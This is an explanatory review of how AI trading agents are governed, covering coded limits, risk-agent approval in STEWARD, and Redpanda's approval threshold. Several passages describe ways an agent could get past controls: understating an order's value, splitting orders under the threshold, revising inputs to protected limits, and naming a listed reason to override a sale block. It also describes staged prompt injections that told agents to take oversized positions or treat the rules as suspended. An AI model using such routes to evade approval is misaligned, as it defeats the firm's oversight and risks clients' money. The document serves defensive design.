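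*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports its case for coded limits with disputed evidence from another paper's experiment. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. The prompt contained advice on position sizes and risk. Separate software limited each position to 15% of the account and rejected trades the account could not pay for. All six models lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%.

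Wang and colleagues write that only the coded limits held and that the models often ignored the advice in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues do not report measuring whether the models followed that advice. They attribute the differences in results mainly to the accuracy of the models' predictions, most of which were about the weather. A model could follow all the advice on position sizes and still lose money on bad forecasts, so the losses do not show that prompt rules failed. The studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues are better evidence because they counted violations.

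**Splitting the work.** An agent that follows a rule still needs the relevant facts, which can get lost when agents pass work to one another. Li and Wang (2026) studied this in *Governance at the Boundary*, using a bank's checks on customers' identities and possible money laundering. They put the bank's full policy manual in the prompt and compared three designs. In the first, a single agent handled the case. In the second, three agents worked in sequence, each seeing only the previous one's summary. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to specialised subagents and saw only their written reports.

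They ran 100 versions of five scenarios on each design, with two models. The table shows how often a relevant fact that an agent had discovered dropped out of the summaries, in cases where it had to cross two handoffs in the divided designs:

| Model | Single agent | Sequence | Coordinator and subagents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

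The losses caused both missed referrals and unnecessary ones. When a summary left out a company's hidden owner, the deciding agent failed to refer a risky customer for review. The agent also referred a harmless customer who shared a politician's name, because a summary left out the birth date that showed they were different people.

Overall, the system completed the task, avoided critical violations and made the right decision about referral in only 8 of 596 runs. Single agents failed almost as badly as teams, and nearly half of all runs ended early, so this figure is weak evidence about which design is best. Both models are also fairly weak, and Li and Wang do not claim that the losses would be as large with frontier models. They suggest specifying in advance what a handoff must contain. The Self-Driving Portfolio partly does this, because its agents exchange files with set fields and each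 agent reads the policy for itself, though a fact that fits none of the fields could still get lost.

Developers could also train a system to follow a policy instead of prompting it to. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) did this with a portfolio system that learned by trial and error. Without an outside check, the system broke its mandate on 4.8% of test days. A simple formula that kept the portfolio weights within the limits never broke the mandate and earned a better risk-adjusted return than any of the systems trained to comply.

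Most researchers who build trading agents have not added such outside limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated 15 academic designs and audited the code of seven. None of the seven enforced a loss limit outside the language model.

### Turning three clauses into rules

**"No holding may exceed 20%."** The gate in the first example already calculates a holding's weight after a purchase, but the clause leaves open, among other things, whether to measure the holding at its cost or its current value. Suppose an account of $1,000,000 includes $190,000 of one share, bought at the current price. If the share rises by 20%, the holding grows to $228,000 and the account to $1,038,000, so the holding is now 22% of the account without any trade. Zhang and colleagues based their 15% limit on cost. A 20% limit on the same basis would let the agent buy another $17,600 of the share, taking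 its weight at current value to almost 24%.

The gate also needs to treat sales differently from purchases. If it refuses every order that leaves a holding above 20%, it will block a sale that reduces a holding from 24% to 21%. Someone must decide which holdings count together toward a limit. In *Prediction Arena*, one account lost 9% in a single session when several related positions settled at a loss together, although each position had its own limit. Wang and colleagues add a limit on the total invested in contracts tied to the same event.

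**"No portfolio change without risk approval."** This clause is mostly about who did what, and software can check that if it gets the facts from the right places:

```
when the agent submits a new order or an amendment:

  order    = account, security, side, quantity,
             limit price, expiry        # from the submission
  proposer = who submitted it           # from the login system
  approval = signed approval            # from the risk department's system
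  approver = who signed it              # from the signature
  register = who may approve, and which
             desk controls whom         # from compliance
  used     = approvals already spent    # from the gate's own log
  now      = current time               # from the gate's clock

  refuse if any of these facts is missing
  refuse if the signature is invalid
  refuse if register does not allow approver to approve
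  refuse if approver and proposer are the same,
         or the same desk controls both
  refuse if approval covers a different order
  refuse if approval has expired or is in used

  add approval to used, then send order to the broker
```

The agent supplies only the order, because otherwise it could approve its own trades. The last two refusals make this a bound approval. Gong and colleagues use a signed token for bound approval.

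The code depends on an accurate register. If a risk officer moves to the trading desk and compliance does not update the entry, the gate will still accept that officer's approvals, even though they are no longer independent. The firm must also define what counts as a "change". Cancelling an unfilled sell order does not alter any holding, but it leaves the account with shares that the risk officer expected it to sell.

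**"Investments must suit the client."** Suitability depends on the client's income, debts, other savings, plans and reaction to losses. The firm's records don't include all of these facts, and the facts change. Two competent advisers who knew all of them might still disagree about what suits the client.

A firm can turn part of the clause into numbers. *OpenPM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model converts a phrase such as "a cautious retiree" into fixed limits, which the software then enforces. The system's conservative setting allows at most 5% in any one company and requires 10% in cash. A portfolio of 18 volatile technology shares at 5% each, with the rest in cash, would meet both limits, but few advisers would recommend it to a cautious retiree.

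The conversion can also go wrong. If the description is contradictory or the model's confidence is low, OpenPM flags the problem and uses the "balanced" setting, which allows 10% per company. That is reasonable for a research tool, but it could expose a real client to more risk than they wanted. A system that failed closed would stop until someone asked the client.

### What code, signatures and people can each establish

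Gong and colleagues divide the things a firm must govern into three groups. Software can enforce encodable ones, such as a list of approved signers. With attestable ones, software can verify who signed a statement and when, but not whether it is true. Human ones call for judgement or legal responsibility. The authors devised the division for programs that run on a blockchain, but it works for any gate. Applied to the three clauses, it gives:

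| Clause | Encodable | Attestable | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% limit | The calculation and the refusal | The broker's statement of holdings and prices | Whether 20% is a sensible limit |
| Risk approval | Valid signature, permitted approver, exact order, expiry | The approver's statement that they reviewed the trade | Whether the approver understood it |
| Suitability | Banned assets, numerical limits | The client's signed account of income and goals | Whether the portfolio suits the client |

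All three clauses need some human judgement. For the 20% limit, people can make that judgement once, when they set the number, and the gate can then work alone. Suitability needs fresh judgement whenever the client's life changes. It also often depends on comparisons or on what happens after the trade, so Gong and colleagues leave it to independent monitoring. Their gate still checks a client's specific restrictions before each order.

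### Changing a rule and finding a wrong one

The Self-Driving Portfolio includes a "meta agent" that compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the other agents' prompts and code. It is not allowed to edit the policy statement or the files that tell agents how to comply with it. A person must approve any change above a "materiality threshold", and the system logs every change.

These restrictions protect the wording of the 6% tracking-error limit, but perhaps not its effect. While improving the code that estimates $\Sigma$, the meta agent could make every portfolio appear closer to the benchmark without changing the policy. Ang and colleagues do not say whether that code counts as a compliance file, who decides that a change is material, or whether several small changes count together. A safer arrangement would protect every input to a hard limit as strictly as the limit itself.

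Gong and colleagues recommend the same separation of duties for changing rules as for making trades. A firm could require more signatures to raise a limit than to approve an order, and add a delay before the new limit takes effect. It must also decide what happens to approvals granted under the old rule that the agent has not yet used. Even with these controls, several people can approve a bad change.

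A mistake in a rule is harder to find than a mistake in applying it. A firm can replay old orders through the gate to confirm that it applied the rules correctly, but Gong and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the rules were right. If a badly written 20% limit blocks a sale from 24% to 21%, a replay will confirm that the gate was supposed to block it. A test case would expose the error if someone who knows the policy's purpose, and ideally didn't write the code, wrote down the expected answer first. Gong and colleagues have the firm rerun its test cases after every material change.

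Refusals and exceptions can also help the firm spot problems with its rules. If traders keep asking for exceptions to the same limit, the limit may be too tight or may measure the wrong thing. Similarly, if flags show that the agents miss a soft target every quarter, the target may need changing. A missing or overly loose rule produces none of these signs. The cautious retiree's 18 technology shares would pass every check, and the firm would discover the problem only if someone compared the portfolio with what the client needs.

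## STEWARD: a risk agent that must approve each morning's trades

The Self-Driving Portfolio relies on its agents to respect the hard limits in its investment policy. STEWARD, a system in which nine agents trade US shares without human intervention, enforces its hard limits in ordinary code. A risk agent must then approve any trades the code allows. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and reports on five months of trading in a paper account, which uses simulated money and live prices.

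### From analyst reports to an order

Each morning, four analyst agents study news, company filings, economic data and share prices. They pass structured reports to a Portfolio Manager agent, which chooses target weights. For each target, it must give its reasons, its confidence and a condition that would prove the idea wrong. It never sees a raw headline or filing, so a sentence planted in an article could reach it only through the news analyst's summary.

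The agents only return structured records, and ordinary code deals with the broker. The code turns each target into an order and attaches a stop to every purchase, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. If no agent has suggested a stop, the code places it two "average true ranges" below the purchase price. One average true range is roughly how far the share moves in a typical day. The code then works out how many shares to buy:

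$$n = \min\left(\frac{wE}{p},\ \frac{0.005\,E}{p-s}\right)$$

where $w$ is the target weight, $E$ the value of the account, $p$ the share price and $s$ the stop. The second term keeps the loss at the stop to 0.5% of the account. Suppose the Portfolio Manager wants 10% of a $100,000 account in a share that costs $50 and typically moves $2 a day. The target alone would allow 200 shares. With the stop at $46, each share could lose $4, so the loss budget of $500 allows only 125 shares, or $6,250 worth.

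Before the risk agent sees the plan, a blocking risk engine, which is also ordinary code, rejects any purchase that would

- take a single position above 20% of the account;
- take a single sector above 40%;
- take net exposure above 90% (the invested share of the account, after subtracting positions that gain when the market falls);
- spend more cash than the account holds;
- go ahead without a stop.

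After a 3% loss in one day, the engine rejects every purchase. All of these are hard blocks.

### What the Risk Manager can do

The plan then goes to the Risk Manager, a language-model agent that can approve it, reject it, edit individual orders or shrink all the purchases by the same factor. It cannot approve anything the engine has blocked. Its edits also go back through the engine, according to the documentation published with the code (*quant-agent*, which Feng wrote as yebof). The Risk Manager therefore cannot raise a position to 25%.

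The Risk Manager must make six checks, including whether the plan contradicts the analysts' ratings, whether the prices of the planned purchases tend to move together, and whether a company is about to report earnings. Another check compares the possible gain with the possible loss. If the technical analyst, the agent that studies prices, expects the $50 share to reach $56, the possible gain is $6 and the possible loss at the stop is $4. The ratio of 1.5 is the Risk Manager's normal minimum.

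Code computes this ratio, so neither agent can get the arithmetic wrong. But the $56 forecast comes from another agent. A forecast of $54 would make the ratio 1.0, so an optimistic analyst can make a weak trade look acceptable. The Portfolio Manager can also argue for an exception for its own trade by naming a catalyst (an event that should move the price), and the Risk Manager may then accept a lower ratio.

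A risk agent is most useful where a fixed limit is too crude. yebof gives the example of Nvidia and Alphabet, which STEWARD's data provider puts in different sectors although both are large technology-related companies exposed to AI. The 40% sector limit would miss the concentration from holding both. The engine therefore warns the Risk Manager when a purchase and the holdings that closely track it would together exceed half the portfolio, and the Risk Manager decides whether to cut the order. This is a soft block, but unlike Citigroup's trader, the agent that proposed the trade cannot dismiss it.

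The approval step fails closed. If a call to the Risk Manager's model fails, the code retries up to seven times and then tries a model from a second vendor. If that model also fails, or the answer does not fit the required format, the code rejects the plan.

STEWARD does not use bound approvals. After the Risk Manager approves a plan, the code can still reduce an order, move a stop that is too close to the price, or skip a share whose price has moved more than 5%. This is less dangerous than letting an agent make the changes, because the code follows fixed rules and cannot substitute a different trade.

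### Sales that need no approval

Only the morning session can open positions. At midday and shortly before the close, a different agent, the Position Reviewer, decides whether to keep, reduce or sell each holding, or to raise its stop. It must judge whether the original reason for owning the share still applies, so it needs different instructions from an agent that reviews new plans. It cannot add to the account's holdings, so its worst mistake is to sell something worth keeping.

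These sales do not go to the Risk Manager, and neither do sales triggered by stops or by a circuit breaker. The circuit breaker checks the account every 30 minutes without using a language model and sells everything after a 3% daily loss. STEWARD therefore enforces the rule "no portfolio change without independent risk approval" only for the morning's plan. Applying the rule to every change would be risky in a system that fails closed, because an outage at the Risk Manager could leave the account unable to sell a falling share.

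yebof reports that repeated unreviewed sales once cut a holding by 73% in a single day, although the case for owning it was getting stronger. The code now blocks a second sale of the same share on the same day unless the agent cites a reason from a list of serious ones. The agent writes the reason itself, so it can override the block by using the right words.

### Why the system cannot rewrite its risk agent

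STEWARD revises some of its own prompts. At the end of each quarter, a "reflector" agent studies the results and proposes short additions to other agents' prompts. If the reflector could edit the Risk Manager's prompt, it might respond to a missed rally by making the Risk Manager less strict.

Each proposal from the reflector must name its target from a fixed list of six agents, which omits the Risk Manager and the Position Reviewer. The code discards any proposal that names either of them, and the program that edits the prompts checks the target again.

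This protects the Risk Manager's instructions, but not everything it reads. The technical analyst is on the list, so a revision could make the analyst's price forecasts more optimistic and raise the ratios that the Risk Manager checks. The Self-Driving Portfolio's meta agent has a similar loophole. The protection has also rarely been used so far. The reflector has run twice and made one proposal each time, and the code applied only the second, which concerned the agent that reviews each day's results.

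### Five months of simulated money

STEWARD traded for 102 days, from 8 April to 10 September 2026, starting with $100,000. The Risk Manager rejected 4 of 90 plans and made 146 edits to order details. These counts do not show whether the rejections and edits were right.

Feng and colleagues estimated its effect by simulating what the Portfolio Manager's recorded targets would have earned with and without the later steps. In the table, the worst fall is the largest drop from a peak, and the Sharpe ratio is return per unit of volatility.

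| Portfolio | Return | Volatility | Worst fall | Sharpe ratio | Average invested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets only (simulated) | 15.4% | 13.7% | 4.7% | 2.52 | 93% |
| Targets and exit rules (simulated) | 11.6% | 15.0% | 4.7% | 1.80 | 76% |
| Targets, exit rules and Risk Manager (simulated) | 12.2% | 11.9% | 4.5% | 2.33 | 79% |
| Actual paper account | 5.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 1.39 | 56% |
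| S&P 500 index fund | 12.4% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 2.28 | – |
| 56% index fund, 44% Treasury bills | 7.5% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 2.52 | 56% |

With exit rules in place, the Risk Manager's changes cut volatility from 15.0% to 11.9% and slightly raised the return. The portfolio was no less invested on average, so the improvement must have come from what it held and when. These results are the best evidence that the risk agent helped. But the simulation that used only the targets, without exit rules or the Risk Manager, had the highest return and Sharpe ratio. Feng and colleagues did not simulate the Risk Manager without the exit rules, so it may mainly have offset a problem that those rules created. Each simulation also follows a single path through one rising market and assumes that every order fills.

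Of the 492 real orders, 180 expired or were cancelled. The engine trimmed others, and intraday price moves triggered stops that the simulation would have missed. The account was therefore only 56% invested on average and earned 5.0%, while the index fund earned 12.4%. Caution explains only part of the gap, because an investor who put 56% in the index fund and the rest in Treasury bills would have earned more, with less volatility and a smaller worst fall. Feng and colleagues say that 102 days are too few to measure skill, and they do not claim that STEWARD beats the market.

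STEWARD did much better when semiconductor shares slumped. Between 22 June and 29 July, a fund of these shares fell 24.6% while the account lost 0.3%. The agents had sold the account's semiconductor holdings in May, after conditions they had set in advance were met. Those sales were the main reason for the small loss, since neither a veto on new purchases nor a position limit would have removed shares the account already owned.

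### What the fixed rules did on their own

Feng and colleagues also tested the fixed rules without any AI, on 80 shares from 2015 to 2026. Each week a program bought ten shares, chosen either at random or because they had recently risen the most. The rules reduced the worst fall in all 50 runs of the random version, from a median of 37% to 28%. They also lowered the median return from 17% to 14% a year and hardly changed the Sharpe ratio. When the program bought the shares that had risen the most, the rules cut the worst fall from 61% to 33%.

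The circuit breaker accounted for most of the reduction in the worst fall, at least for the recent risers. With only the other rules, their worst fall was 60%. The breaker never had to sell anything in the paper account, so the backtest mostly supports a rule that played no part in the live result. In the 2026 semiconductor slump, the rules cut the worst fall for the recent risers from 46% to 27%, which is still a heavy loss.

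The researchers selected the 80 shares in 2026, when they could already see which companies had done well. The annual returns are therefore inflated, but comparing results with and without the rules is still useful.

A paper account cannot show how the system's own orders would move prices. At this size the effect would be tiny, since no position may exceed about $20,000. The effect was serious in Citigroup's mistaken sale, and it could be for a large fund, especially when a circuit breaker sells everything into a falling market. Simulated money also gives nobody a reason to attack the system.

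Feng and colleagues therefore staged their own attacks by planting text in the recorded inputs of ten mornings. One text was an order to put 45% of the account in one share. The other was a headline that promised a 300% gain and said managers were switching off their stops. The news analyst left both out of its report every time. The researchers then put both texts directly into the Portfolio Manager's input, along with a third that declared the rules suspended and demanded 60% in a fund that bets against the market. The Portfolio Manager followed none of them in 30 attempts.

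The Portfolio Manager refused every time, so these attacks never tested the Risk Manager. The 45% and 60% orders would have failed anyway, since the required format allows no target above 20%. An injected order for 10% would pass that limit, and the Risk Manager might then have to stop it. Thirty failures in a row are also consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. And a false report that a company had won a large contract could influence the Portfolio Manager without containing any instruction or extreme claim that would reveal the attack.

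### Earlier designs: risk as part of the debate

Earlier trading agents usually treated risk assessment as one input to a discussion. The best-known design, *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), is modelled on the departments of a trading firm. Analysts report to researchers who argue for and against a share, and a trader agent proposes a decision. Three risk agents, one risk-seeking, one neutral and one cautious, then debate the proposal. A fund manager agent reads the debate, decides what to adjust and approves the trade.

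This design has a final approver, but the approval concludes a debate rather than enforcing a limit. If the debate persuades the fund manager that a 30% position is reasonable, nothing in the described workflow stops the trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* similarly notes that the risk team works through messages and debate and has no direct control over execution. Another design, QuantAgent, includes a risk agent in its description but not in its released code.

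Xiao and colleagues credit the risk debates with keeping losses small. Their test covered three months of 2024 and compared the whole system with simple strategies such as buying and holding, so it cannot show what the risk agents contributed. The Sharpe ratio for Apple shares was 8.21, so high that the researchers rechecked their calculations. They attributed it to a period with few setbacks.

*Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that complete systems with integrated risk control are still uncommon. It distinguishes debate, in which agents challenge one another before a decision, from gating. STEWARD's engine is a gate. Its Risk Manager is between the two, because it uses judgement as a debater would but can stop the plan as a gate can.

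### Would the risk agent notice the same mistake?

The Risk Manager's approval counts as independent because the Portfolio Manager cannot change the Risk Manager's instructions. This does not settle whether regulators would accept an AI approver. The two agents could also still make the same mistakes. According to yebof, all nine of STEWARD's agents have run on Claude Opus 4.7 by default since 11 May 2026. The Risk Manager and the Portfolio Manager also rely on some of the same analysts' reports.

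Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two ways such systems fail. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each agent misjudges a proportion $p$ of trades, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The proportion that both misjudge is

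$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each agent is wrong on 10% of trades and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1%, so the second agent catches nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on about 4.5% of trades, and the second agent catches just over half of the first one's mistakes.

Researchers have measured correlations of this size among AI judges, models that evaluate text or other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

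$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

On about 5% of the items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

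Forecasting is closer to trading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions, so the comparison is rough.

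STEWARD's records suggest that its Risk Manager and Portfolio Manager may overlook the same risks. After the first 52 trading days, the system had graded 20 purchases as wrong. In 14 of them, the Portfolio Manager had bought despite a current, high-confidence warning in the news. The Risk Manager had approved all 14, although it may have reduced the size of some. The evidence is weak because the system selected these purchases after seeing how they turned out, and some good purchases may also have gone ahead despite similar warnings. The number of such purchases fell to three in the next quarter.

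### Making the approver more independent

The obvious remedy is to run the risk agent on another company's model. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) tested whether adding a second model helps find errors in software and technical documents. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

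The gain may have come from using a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Song could not check the same-model reviews against the model's raw output, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Switching the Risk Manager to a different model would be easy, because STEWARD's settings allow a different model for each agent and all its language-model calls together cost about $4.40 per trading day. But none of Feng and colleagues' experiments changes the Risk Manager's model, so nobody knows how many more bad trades a different one would catch. Even a different kind of AI may share some of the other agents' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind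 of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated.

STEWARD's Risk Manager sees the technical analyst's original ratings as well as the Portfolio Manager's plan. It can therefore notice if the plan misrepresents a rating, but it has no obvious way to tell if the rating itself is wrong. If the news analyst reports a false story as true, the Portfolio Manager and Risk Manager may both rely on that report. A firm could give its risk agent independent information, such as a separate price feed, positions taken directly from the broker, and access to the original sources. However, access to the sources would also expose the risk agent to any instructions planted in them.

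Hiding the proposer's reasoning from the reviewer seems to do little by itself. In Song's experiment, the same model found much the same errors whether it reviewed the work in the original conversation or in a fresh one.

**Fixed rules come first.** Code that checks a position against a 20% limit does not share a language model's blind spots, so it still works when both agents are wrong. It cannot recognise a bad trade, but it limits the damage. For example, if bad news overnight makes the 125 shares bought at $50 open at $30, they cannot be sold at the $46 stop because nobody is buying at that price. The account loses $2,500, five times the intended maximum but only 2.5% of its value.

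The protection is weaker when the same mistake affects many purchases. If both agents are wrong about a whole sector, the account could have 40% of its value in that sector, and a 40% fall in the sector would cost 16% of the account. A lower sector limit would reduce that loss but also rule out more good trades.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a related argument about whole markets in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their mathematical model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a foundation model that they all share. Only preventing the harmful action or reducing the shared dependence lowers that risk. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large the problem is in practice. But the result suggests that a firm gains little from adding a third or fourth reviewer built on the same foundation model.

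A firm can measure how much its risk agent adds. It could plant realistic faults in old trading plans, such as a hidden concentration or an outdated price, and give the risk agent the faulty plans that the Portfolio Manager's model accepts. The share it approves is how often it misses faults that the Portfolio Manager's model also missed. If that share is high, the firm could change the risk agent's model or data, tighten the fixed limits, or send the largest trades to a person.

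## Redpanda's wealth management demo: an approval threshold set in the infrastructure

STEWARD's risk agent reviews every morning's purchases, whereas in a May 2026 demonstration by the data company Redpanda, AI agents place smaller trades on their own and a person must approve larger ones. The dollar threshold is a setting in Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane, software that carries messages, data requests and tool calls between agents and other systems. Akidau and colleagues at Redpanda designed it so that the agents can't read or change this setting. The company made the software generally available on Amazon's cloud in June 2026, according to Redpanda's *Governing AI agents in production* (2026).

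### From research to an order

Three agents manage portfolios for several clients. They communicate only through message channels, which are queues that one program writes to and another reads.

- The Signal Agent searches for market news in a continuous loop and posts its findings to a separate channel for each client.
- The Decision Agent reads the findings, looks up the client's holdings, buying power and past prices, and posts a recommended trade with an estimated amount and its reasons.
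- The Execution Agent reads the orders that the infrastructure has released and submits them to the broker.

Between the Decision Agent and the Execution Agent, ordinary code compares the estimated amount with the threshold. If the threshold is $10,000, a $6,000 purchase goes straight to the Execution Agent, while a $15,000 purchase waits in an approval app for a reviewer. If the reviewer approves the order, the app forwards it for execution. Otherwise the system discards it and records the refusal. The threshold doesn't affect the Decision Agent's message, because it is not in the agent's prompt and the code applies it only after the agent has finished.

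Therefore, only large orders get independent approval. A firm with the rule "no portfolio change without independent risk approval" would have to set the threshold at zero, so a person would have to review every trade. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that a fleet of agents can produce more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve them without much thought.

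### Credentials and other routes to the broker

Each agent has its own credential for the message system. The Signal Agent's credential lets it write to the signal channels but not read or write orders. The Execution Agent's credential lets it read released orders but not approve any. Even if an attacker takes control of the Signal Agent through a planted article, the agent cannot post an order.

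It can post false research, though, and the Decision Agent may act on it. A purchase below the threshold would then reach the broker without any agent exceeding its permissions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), written by researchers at the bank Santander, describes this as a general weakness of checking agents one at a time, because permissions that are valid individually can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised.

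Redpanda's software also controls which client an agent is working for. All requests to the broker pass through a gateway, a program that checks each tool call and forwards it. When the Decision Agent asks for a client's holdings, the gateway identifies the client from the agent's credential and adds the client's identity to the request, so the agent does not name the client itself. The agent gets the right client's holdings even if it has confused two clients or read an instruction to look at someone else's account.

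These controls work only if every request to the broker goes through the gateway. Redpanda can run agents in sandboxes that restrict their network access, but the demo's agents run on Google's cloud, outside Redpanda's platform, where a leftover broker key would let an agent bypass the gateway. The Decision Agent also has to read account data from the same broker that accepts orders, so its credential should let it read that data but not place orders. Redpanda's gateway can enforce this restriction, although the paper does not list which broker functions each agent may call.

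### The audit trail and its assumptions

The infrastructure attaches an identifier to each request and passes it along at every step, which links the original research query to the model calls, tool calls, any human approval and the broker's confirmation. The agents do not write these records, so they cannot leave out a step or invent one. Redpanda stores the records in an immutable log, according to Redpanda's *Transcripts*. The product's list of traces showed only agent runs until a release on 20 November 2026 added calls made directly through the gateway (Redpanda's *Release Notes* (2026)). An investigator would want to see those calls because they may come from a program that nobody registered as an agent.

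The log contains only what passes through the platform, so a trade placed with a stray broker key would be missing. It also records the reasons the Decision Agent gave, which may not be what led to the trade.

Akidau and colleagues call the trail tamper-proof, assuming the platform itself is secure. They trust the administrators, the gateways, the message system, the login system and the log, but not the agents or any external tools the agents use. The design therefore does not protect against an administrator who raises the threshold to $1 million by mistake.

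Akidau and colleagues report no measured evaluation of the system, such as how many bad orders it stopped or how many good ones it delayed. They leave the cost and delay of the gateways to future work. The demo shows that a firm can build this arrangement from existing cloud services and a real broker's interface, but not how well it works under attack.

### Can an agent understate an order?

The approval check comes after the Decision Agent, so the agent cannot edit the threshold or skip the comparison. Akidau and colleagues claim that this also stops a confused or compromised agent from avoiding approval by misreporting an order's estimated value, but the code compares the threshold with the estimate that the agent supplies.

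Suppose the agent recommends buying 300 shares that now cost $50 each, a purchase of $15,000. If it uses an outdated price of $20, it will report $6,000. The comparison works as designed and releases the order without approval. An agent following a planted instruction could deliberately report the same figure.

The claim would hold if the reported amount determined the size of the order. If the broker is told to "buy $6,000 worth of this share", for example, reporting a lower amount only makes the purchase smaller. The paper does not specify whether the order uses the estimated amount or a separate number of shares. Even if it uses the amount, the Execution Agent would have to pass it on unchanged, and that agent is also untrusted in the security model.

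For an order in shares, the gate has to calculate the value itself:

$$v = q \times m \times p$$

Here $q$ is the quantity in the order that the broker will receive, and $p$ is the price. The multiplier $m$ is 1 for shares and usually 100 for US stock options, since one contract normally covers 100 shares. An agent that omitted the multiplier would report a $20,000 options purchase as $200.

The gate can read $q$ from the order, but it should request the price from the broker or a market data service with its own credential. Using a price that the Decision Agent supplied would bring back the original problem. For a purchase with a limit price, the gate can use the limit, because the broker may not pay more than that. A limit on a sale is only a minimum, so the gate should use the market price if it is higher. If no price is available, the gate should hold the order rather than substitute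 a number, as Citigroup's system did.

The order's value also has to be calculated after the last point where an agent can change the order. In the demo, the threshold applies to the Decision Agent's message, and the Execution Agent submits the order afterwards. If the Execution Agent changes 120 shares to 1,200, the threshold check misses the error because it has already run. Knight Capital's checks also ran too early to catch errors of this kind. Redpanda's gateway handles the final call to the broker, so it could calculate the value then and compare the order with the one that the threshold code or the reviewer released. The paper does not describe such a comparison or give approvals an expiry time.

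### Three orders of $4,000

Correct values would still not be enough if the gate looked at each order separately. Suppose the Decision Agent buys $4,000 of the same share for one client three times in a day:

| Order | Value | $10,000 threshold on each order | Total for the day | $10,000 threshold on the total |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Morning | $4,000 | Released | $4,000 | Released |
| Midday | $4,000 | Released | $8,000 | Released |
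| Afternoon | $4,000 | Released | $12,000 | Held for approval |

The client ends up with $12,000 worth of the stock, although a single order for that amount would have gone to a person for approval. This can happen without any attempt to avoid approval. The Signal Agent searches continuously, so three articles about the same company could lead to three purchases.

Hiding the threshold from the agents makes deliberate splitting harder, but they could still estimate the threshold. The Decision Agent can look up the client's holdings, so it could notice that small trades it recommends soon appear in the account, while larger ones take hours or never appear.

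To catch accumulation, the gate needs a running total. Let $S$ be the value of orders it has already released for the client in the past 24 hours without human approval. It releases a new order of value $v$ only if

$$S + v \le 10{,}000$$

If the total reset at midnight, the agent could trade $8,000 late one evening and another $8,000 the next morning without approval. If sales offset purchases, it could sell $9,000 of one stock and buy $9,000 of another, and the total would be zero. The gate must also add each order to $S$ before it releases the next one, so that three simultaneous orders cannot all pass.

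With only a separate total for each client, a firm can also miss a large combined trade. If the agents buy $4,000 of one company's stock for each of 50 clients, they spend $200,000 without exceeding any client's threshold. A firm that wants to catch the same mistake made for many clients also needs a total across clients.

Redpanda's software can enforce some rules of this kind. Akidau and colleagues give the example of a counter in the gateway that limits an agent to 10 trades an hour. That limit alone would not solve the problem, since ten trades of just under $10,000 come to almost $100,000. Redpanda's product documentation, *Agentic Data Plane*, also describes "kill switch" policies. The software evaluates these policies over a period of time and cuts off an agent at the gateway when one is triggered.

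### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general way to write such rules. For each action that an agent proposes, a policy function calculates the probability that the action would break a rule:

$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1]$$

It has four inputs:

- $A$ is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- $P$ is the path so far, meaning the steps that the agent has already taken on this task.
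- $s^*$ is the action it now proposes.
- $\Sigma$ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the firm's agents.

Most rules return only 0 or 1. The function must give the same answer for the same inputs so an auditor can reproduce a decision.

An ordinary permission list uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, such as whether this agent may place orders. Redpanda's threshold also uses the size of the proposed order. The running total needs $\Sigma$ as well, because $P$ covers only the current task and the three purchases may each belong to a different one. A prompt rule changes what the agent is likely to do but doesn't evaluate any action, so it is not a policy function.

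The paper's clearest example of a rule that needs the shared record involves a financial firm with two agents, one that advises companies on deals and one that trades. The firm has an information barrier between them to keep confidential news of a deal away from trading. The advisory agent reads a file about a pending deal, and $\Sigma$ records that this agent has seen data from one side of the barrier. The advisory agent then asks the trading agent to help with a task.

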